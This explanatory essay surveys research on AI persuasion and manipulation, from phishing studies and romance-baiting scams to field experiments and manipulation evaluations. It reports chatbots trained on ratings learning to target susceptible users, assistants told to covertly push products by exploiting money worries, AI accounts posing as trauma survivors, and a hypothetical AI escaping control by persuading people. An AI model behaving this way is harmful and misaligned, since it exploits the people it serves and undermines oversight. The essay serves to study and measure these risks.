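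Detectors of adversarial images work best when they measure something the attack depends on, and the same seems true of detectors of manipulation. An assistant can leave out where its goal came from, but it can't use someone's money worries as an argument without mentioning them. However, attackers beat the standard detectors of adversarial images by optimizing against them, and nobody optimized these replies to get past the detector.

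### When each failure lowers the next chance

A manipulator who makes 20 attempts on one person, each with a 10% chance of success, succeeds at least once 88% of the time if the person doesn't change. Now suppose that each failure makes the person more suspicious and halves the chance for the next attempt. The probability that all 20 fail is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

so the manipulator succeeds only about 19% of the time. Nearly all of that comes from the first five attempts, and a thousand more would add almost nothing.

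| Effect of each failure on the next chance | Success within 5 attempts | Success within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 18% | 19% |
| Lowers it by a tenth | 35% | 60% |
| None | 41% | 88% |
| Raises it by a tenth | 48% | 99.9% |

Even a mild reaction limits the overall chance of success. If each failure lowers the next attempt's chance by a tenth of its value, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is only 64%, even with unlimited attempts. The last row of the table describes someone who grows more trusting with each conversation, even though the earlier attempts failed.

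When a person changes, the manipulator's data also goes out of date. It takes about 1,560 trials of each message to tell one that works 55% of the time from one that works 50%. If the person changes so much that answers are useless after 100 trials, a manipulator comparing two messages never has more than about 50 usable trials of each. That is enough to detect a difference of about 26 percentage points, but not 5. Running more trials doesn't help, because the earlier answers no longer predict how the person will respond. A classifier's weights stay fixed, so an attacker can keep using every earlier result.

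### Phishing the same staff for months

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. These tests provide some of the best evidence on how people respond to repeated attempts to trick them, because the staff are at work and don't know which emails are tests.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed 19,789 employees of a large American healthcare organization over eight monthly phishing tests. After the first month, 9.7% had clicked on at least one link, and by the eighth month 56% had.

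Staff received about seven and a half emails each and clicked on 12.7% of them. If everyone had the same fixed chance of clicking, about 64% would have clicked at least once. If resisting an email had halved a person's chance of clicking on the next one, about 23% would have. The actual share who clicked at least once was much closer to 64%, so resisting one email seems to have done little to protect people against later ones.

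However, the emails mostly differed from month to month, and many people who didn't click may never have opened them. People can't become suspicious of an attempt they don't notice, but a manipulator who argues with someone face to face or in a chat window can't count on going unnoticed.

The lessons had little effect. Staff assigned to receive lessons clicked on average 1.7 percentage points less often than a control group without them. More than half of the visits to the lesson page ended within ten seconds. The choice of email mattered far more: 1.8% of recipients fell for one about a password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. Ho and colleagues also cite research in which the benefits of other security training disappeared within one to five months.

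Clicking on one test email might even make people more likely to click on the next. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 tests of 19,341 university employees over nearly four years. People who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who hadn't. Part of this gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for that, Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click and the lesson that followed raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, or about an eighth to two thirds of the gap.

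The increase was larger when the next email used similar cues, the opposite of what we would expect if people had learned to recognize the trick. Clicking may have made people bolder because it had no bad consequences. Some lessons largely removed the increase, including those that explained how an email plays on emotions or encouraged people to report it.

Other results differ. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) tested more than 14,000 employees over 15 months and found that such lessons didn't make people more resistant and could make them more susceptible. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) studied more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies and found that unsafe actions roughly halved, from 8.5% to 4.2%, within six months of regular tests and mandatory training. But Ho and colleagues warn that failure rates can also fall because later emails are less convincing,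 which is why they used a control group.

### Beliefs that fade and beliefs that someone corrects

The effect of successful manipulation may fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with expert human persuaders, the AI kept 14% of its effect after five to ten months, while the humans' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4.

The decline probably slows. In the earlier experiments, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after one month. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, only about 1% would have been left after five months. The two sets of experiments used different models and issues, but a small part of the effect may last much longer than the rest.

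An explicit correction works faster. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, an AI promoted a conspiracy theory to participants, and a later conversation corrected its false claims. The correction lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points among people who had talked to the version without safeguards, and by 15.4 points among those who had talked to ordinary GPT-4o. One participant began 49% confident that the government controls behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft, reached 99% after talking to the AI, and ended at 10% after the correction.

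After the correction, people believed the theory less than they had at the start, perhaps because they turned against a theory that someone had lied to them about. But the correction was also a conversation with an AI arguing against the theory, and such conversations lower belief even in people who haven't been misled. The experimenters also told people about the deception straight away, which a manipulator would have no reason to do. A victim who never learns of the deception has no reason to look for a correction.

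### Learning that helps the manipulator

People who talk to a manipulator for longer may become easier to influence. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a seven-day experiment on romance baiting, a scam in which someone builds a relationship with the victim and then exploits it. By the end, participants trusted an AI partner more than a human one, and 46% complied with the AI's request, compared with 18% for the human. One participant briefly suspected that the partner was an AI but felt a close emotional connection to it by the end of the week. According to *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), popular safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations.

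A manipulator who sends friendly messages for a week can get plenty of feedback without visibly failing, because the victim doesn't see the messages as attempts. The manipulator can then wait to make the request until the victim is likely to agree. In the table of 20 attempts, by contrast, every failure lowers the next attempt's chance of success.

Other studies show weaker signs of the same thing. In Sabour and colleagues' emotional scenarios, harmful switches tended to increase over the three problems, though the trend was not quite statistically significant. Costello and colleagues found that people's trust in AI rose after they talked with the AI that promoted conspiracy theories, and rose slightly more than after they talked with the one that debunked them. Small commitments may also lead to larger ones. Hydari and colleagues cite research on social networks in which people who went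 along with the first stage of an attack were more likely to go along with the next.

In the trivia game with a lying assistant, teams relied on it less as the game went on. They learned whether each answer was right, so they had evidence of each lie. People who take advice about a relationship or a political question rarely get such clear feedback, and may have no way to find out that the advice was bad.

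People who become suspicious can leave or ask someone else. Lain and colleagues found that employees who reported suspicious emails could expose a new phishing campaign quickly, and that they kept reporting over long periods. One wary employee can protect a whole company because the others get the same emails. In a private conversation with a chatbot, no one else receives the same messages, so the person gets a second opinion only after seeing a reason to ask for one.

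## Influence outside the laboratory and the risks from AI

The owner of a popular chatbot has a private channel to each of its users and doesn't have to compete for their attention. Laboratory experiments can't easily show how much influence this gives the owner, because the participants have already agreed to discuss a topic.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a custom chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

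The single open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times as much as the eight weeks of covert arguments, which shifted them by 0.034. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 21 percentage points for the conversation and 1 for the covert arguments.

The smaller effect may be zero. If the groups were equal in size and the analysis did not adjust for people's starting views, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 0.085 standard deviations. The true effect could then be as high as 0.12, still only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

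The average shift depends on both how often the policy came up and how persuasive the chatbot was when it did. If the topic came up with only one user in eleven, and those users moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average would be about 0.033. It would be about the same if everyone had discussed the policy and hardly moved. If the problem was a lack of openings, a stronger manipulator could raise the subject itself, although users would be more likely to notice. If the chatbot had plenty of openings and still failed, it would need better arguments or would have to argue more openly. Salvi and colleagues' shopping assistant lost about half of its effect, in logits, when it had to hide its purpose.

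The experiment tested stealth rather than optimization against individuals. Kalla's chatbot was assigned a side and argued it when the conversation gave it an opening. An optimizing system would also measure each user's attitude, try different approaches and keep the ones that worked. It might do better, but it would learn slowly about a topic that users seldom mention. The result is also weak evidence about influence on purchases, investments or relationships, because people bring these up themselves when they want advice.

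Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Kalla does not doubt the models' ability to persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

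### Why laboratory effects are hard to find elsewhere

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a technology this persuasive, available to every campaign and intelligence agency, should have had visible effects by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 American midterm elections. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost badly. Democrats outperformed their polls by about four points in key races, whereas successful Republican advertising should have produced a late swing toward Republicans.

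This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. An advertisement made with AI is still a fixed message, whereas the largest laboratory effects came from live conversations.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how campaigns have also used chatbots to text voters, record their concerns and sometimes try to change their minds. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. According to Tadepalli, only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

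Low engagement alone could hide a large effect. If a campaign texts a million people at that reply rate, 17,000 respond. Even if they all shifted as much as people did in Kalla's open conversation, about 3,600 would change their answer, or less than 0.4% of those texted. If everyone took part in the conversation and the arguments were just as persuasive, 210,000 would change their answer.

Simon considers persuasiveness the easy part and getting people's attention the hard part. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most studies of AI persuasion measure attitude change under enforced exposure, which removes the need to get people's attention. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for such a study may not hold their views very strongly, and that they treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default.

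Reaching people also costs money, which limits how much a campaign can save by using AI. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

A covert experiment on Reddit suggests that the models can still be persuasive when people are willing to listen. Researchers from Zurich used GPT-4o to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the AI accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds. GPT-4o ranked around the 78th percentile when OpenAI had paid contractors rate its arguments in a similar format.

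According to The Decoder, some of the Reddit accounts also posed as survivors of sexual assault or as trauma counsellors, and the researchers used personal data to tailor messages. The two percentiles come from different measures, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the lying or the tailoring helped. Moderators called the experiment unethical psychological manipulation. But Linch argues that being unethical made the experiment more realistic, since people who use AI to cause serious harm won't follow research ethics either.

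So the laboratory effects are probably real, but most of the world lacks the conditions that produce them. The effects extend beyond attitude ratings, since *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. Linch nevertheless gives more weight to the lack of visible influence, and places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional persuader. That estimate covers many skills besides winning arguments, including building relationships and capturing attention.

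A lack of visible influence doesn't prove there was none. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so nobody would notice a 1-point shift.

### Scams that adapt to one victim

Tadepalli's argument covers politics and social media, but not fraud. Long personal scams are the closest thing outside a laboratory to closed-loop optimization against one person. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* describes the three stages of romance-baiting scams, based on interviews with 145 insiders and five victims.

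1. Hook. Workers send out huge numbers of casual messages, such as texts to a "wrong number". They find out each person's age, job, family situation and investment experience, and drop unpromising targets.
2. Line. Over weeks or months, a worker writes frequent personal messages, mirrors the target's interests and gradually brings up investing.
3. Sinker. A senior member of the group persuades the target to invest on a fake platform. The target sees early gains and can often withdraw some real money, which makes the platform look genuine. Then come demands for larger sums.

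At every stage, a scammer can see whether the target is still replying, how warmly, and eventually how much they are paying. Each worker adapts to one target, and managers use what they learn from many targets to refine the scripts for later ones. In a division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% worked on the first two stages of the scam.

These scams can ruin people who never thought of themselves as gullible, but they don't show that a skilled manipulator can get money out of anyone. The groups screen for susceptibility, including loneliness, as well as for wealth. If they could reliably persuade whomever they chose, they would need to screen only for wealth. They screen for susceptibility partly to save on labour, since messaging a reluctant target for months is expensive.

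We also know much more about the victims than about the people who got away. Someone who loses their savings may go to the police or join a support group, while someone who deletes a strange text usually tells nobody. Suppose a group sends a million messages, 5% of people reply, a tenth of those pass the screening, and a fifth of those pay:

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1,000 victims

The success rate is 20% among people who passed the screening and 0.1% among everyone the group approached. Interviews with only the 1,000 victims would make the method seem to work on everyone, because they would leave out the people it failed on.

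In the same paper's seven-day experiment, 46% of participants complied with an AI partner's request and 18% with a human's. There were only 22 participants, so these figures represent roughly ten people and four. Each participant talked to both partners and believed both were human, which makes the comparison fair. The result shows that AI can build trust over a week. It doesn't show how many people would have gone on to pay, because taking people's savings in an experiment would be unethical.

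Scam groups already use language models. If the models made labour cheaper, these groups could approach more people and spend longer on reluctant ones. That could increase the number of victims even if AI were no more persuasive than the workers it replaced.

### A crowd, some victims or one named person

The reliability a manipulator needs depends on the goal.

| Goal | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
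| Shift a crowd | Move 1,000,000 people by 1 percentage point on average | 10,000 changed choices |
| Find victims | Succeed with 0.1% of 1,000,000 people | 1,000 victims |
| Move a named person | Persuade one particular official or engineer | Nothing, unless that person gives in |

Someone who wants to shift a crowd doesn't care which people move. Kalla estimated a 1-point shift from eight weeks of covert arguments, so a similar chatbot with a million users might change about 10,000 answers, or perhaps none, given the margin of error. If 10,000 voters switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 20,000 votes. That could decide a close election, but the influence would have to last until polling day, and the other side can use AI too.

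The evidence of danger is strongest for finding victims, because scammers already do it at great profit. They can tolerate a failure rate of 99.9% if each attempt is cheap. It hardly matters to them if a failed attempt makes someone suspicious, since they move on to someone else. People differ in what they are susceptible to, which makes it hard to influence a particular person but helps a manipulator who can choose whom to target.

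There is least evidence about moving one named person. No experiment in this literature has optimized a persuader against a particular official over months, and a failed attempt could expose the whole plan. Even if a plan depended on only three specific people, and each gave in independently with the 46% probability from the week-long chat experiment, all three would do so only about 10% of the time.

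Some plans that seem to depend on manipulating a particular person would work with any of several people. If any one of ten engineers could copy a secret file, and each attempt had a 46% chance of success, the chance that at least one engineer would give in is 99.8%. With a 5% chance per attempt, it is still 40%. However, those who refuse can raise the alarm, and at the 46% rate more than five of the ten would refuse on average. An organization can lower the manipulator's chance of success from 46% to 21% by requiring two specific people to approve an important action, if their decisions are independent.

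### Learning whom to target

A model can learn to look for susceptible people even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to earn high ratings from its users. A manipulative reply raises the rating by one point with one user in fifty and lowers it by one point with everyone else. If the chatbot manipulates all its users, its average rating falls by 0.96. If it manipulates only the susceptible ones, its average rises by 0.02. Training therefore rewards the chatbot for identifying the susceptible users and manipulating only them.

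Williams and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 by training language models on feedback from simulated users. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, the models learned to target the users most open to manipulation. Testers can easily miss this behaviour. In the example above, a tester who tried the chatbot with 20 random users would have a 67% chance of including no susceptible users.

Later research suggests that real users' ratings could also reward the wrong behaviour. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes Sharma and colleagues' finding that users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked moving people towards false beliefs, or towards actions that conflict with their values, than to ordinary helpful conversations. Training a model on such ratings without other safeguards would teach it to have more of these risky conversations.

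A company can get similar behaviour through instructions alone, as in Jiang and colleagues' tests of customer-service assistants. The researchers first recorded which of two options each model would recommend, then told it to promote the other. Across nine openly available models, the share of replies that promoted the other option rose from 13.9% to 54.1%. It reached 69.3% when the instructions promised points for success and asked the model to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared.

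The models didn't exploit every weakness. The instruction to promote an option raised exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more when a customer mentioned money worries than when a customer said money was no issue. The difference was 6.7 points for emotional distress. Models exploited customers who lacked knowledge slightly less often than knowledgeable ones, and having nobody to talk to made no clear difference. One model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, hardly followed the instructions and pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of its replies, so developers can evidently build models that refuse to do this.

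### Manipulative replies and their success

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the most manipulative model is also the most dangerous, in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers also told the model either to use manipulative tactics or not to deceive anyone.

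Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model in the conversation was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when that model was given only the goal. Yet people in the two groups were about equally likely to change their views on the policy or take action, such as agreeing to sign a petition. Both groups changed more than the people who read cards.

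On the other topics, instructing the model to manipulate made people more likely to strengthen their existing view about an investment and to change their preferred supplement, but it made no significant difference to most outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues therefore conclude that a model's tendency to manipulate doesn't consistently predict its success.

Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, and disparaging other groups with more. This doesn't prove that fear appeals backfire, because the model may have used them mainly on people who were already resisting. A list of psychological tactics also gave no measurable advantage to Sabour and colleagues' advisers with hidden goals, so it seems that ordinary one-sided advice can produce most of the influence.

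A company that counts its model's manipulative replies measures how the model behaves, which matters in itself, but it still needs experiments to learn how people respond. One experiment isn't enough, because the model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, and results in India generally differed from those in Britain and the United States.

### Whether AI persuasion could become superhuman

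Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. AI is already superhuman at persuasion in a narrow sense, since it has out-argued champion debaters in text conversations.

Those experiments may understate the risk. Ethical rules limit how much a persuader can lie or threaten, the models in published studies are often out of date, and none of the debates gave an AI a year to study one person. Nothing suggests that the best human persuaders have reached the limit of what is possible. Getting people's attention may be only a temporary obstacle, because people give chatbots opportunities to influence them when they ask about their health, money and relationships. An AI system trying to escape human control wouldn't have to persuade the public. Tadepalli describes the worry that such a system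 could talk people into acting on its behalf before it could act in the world alone.

A method of persuasion that works on nearly everyone may not exist. The AI that beat the debaters seems to have had an advantage because it supplied information quickly, but that advantage is limited because people can read only so much. Human fraudsters, advertisers and politicians have had strong reasons to find a reliable method, and they still fail with most people.

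Persuaders also face competition outside the laboratory. People can ask a friend or another AI, and a correction can undo a false belief. Costello and colleagues found that people wrote much better mock social media posts after talking to an AI that debunked a conspiracy theory, while an AI that promoted the theory had little effect on what people posted. False beliefs may therefore spread less readily than true ones, even when an AI is equally good at instilling both. The results of persuasion also come slowly and are hard to measure, whereas a model can check its answer to a mathematical problem. Tadepalli sees the gap between laboratory and real-world persuasion as a warning that progress on tests may not carry over to other skills whose results are slow and hard to measure.

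The sceptics currently have the better evidence on elections, but not on fraud, because scammers can choose whom to pursue and need only a few successes. Both sides are extrapolating when they argue about a far more capable system trying to influence one chosen person.

### What the rules cover and what the tests measure

Google used methods from Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind to produce the manipulation results it published with Gemini 3 Pro, including those in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. By this definition, even a failed attempt to manipulate someone is harmful, and a successful one may cause further harm through what the person then does.

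European Union law focuses more on outcomes. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that seriously harmed a few people could meet this harm condition even if it barely affected the average user. The voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

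The tests mostly measure averages. Akbulut and colleagues compare the odds of each outcome between groups, and leave highly personalized techniques aimed at vulnerable people to future work. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organization FAR.AI, argues that most existing tests measure how often persuasion succeeds, and so overlook vulnerable audiences who weren't part of the test; even a low success rate matters for the most serious crimes.

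An ordinary experiment has almost no chance of detecting such a rate. If 20% of people would take some action anyway, manipulation might raise the share to 20.1%. With about 3,400 people in each group, as across Akbulut and colleagues' studies, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.9 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting the effect would require about 2.5 million people per group. But the same manipulation would produce 1,000 extra cases among a million users.

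Rare successes are much easier to rule out if people almost never take the action without being manipulated, such as sending their savings to a stranger. If 3,000 people took the test and none sent their savings, a tester could be 95% confident that the rate among similar people was below 0.1%. But the tester would have to seriously try to defraud 3,000 people, so experiments with real participants use small bonuses and invented products instead.
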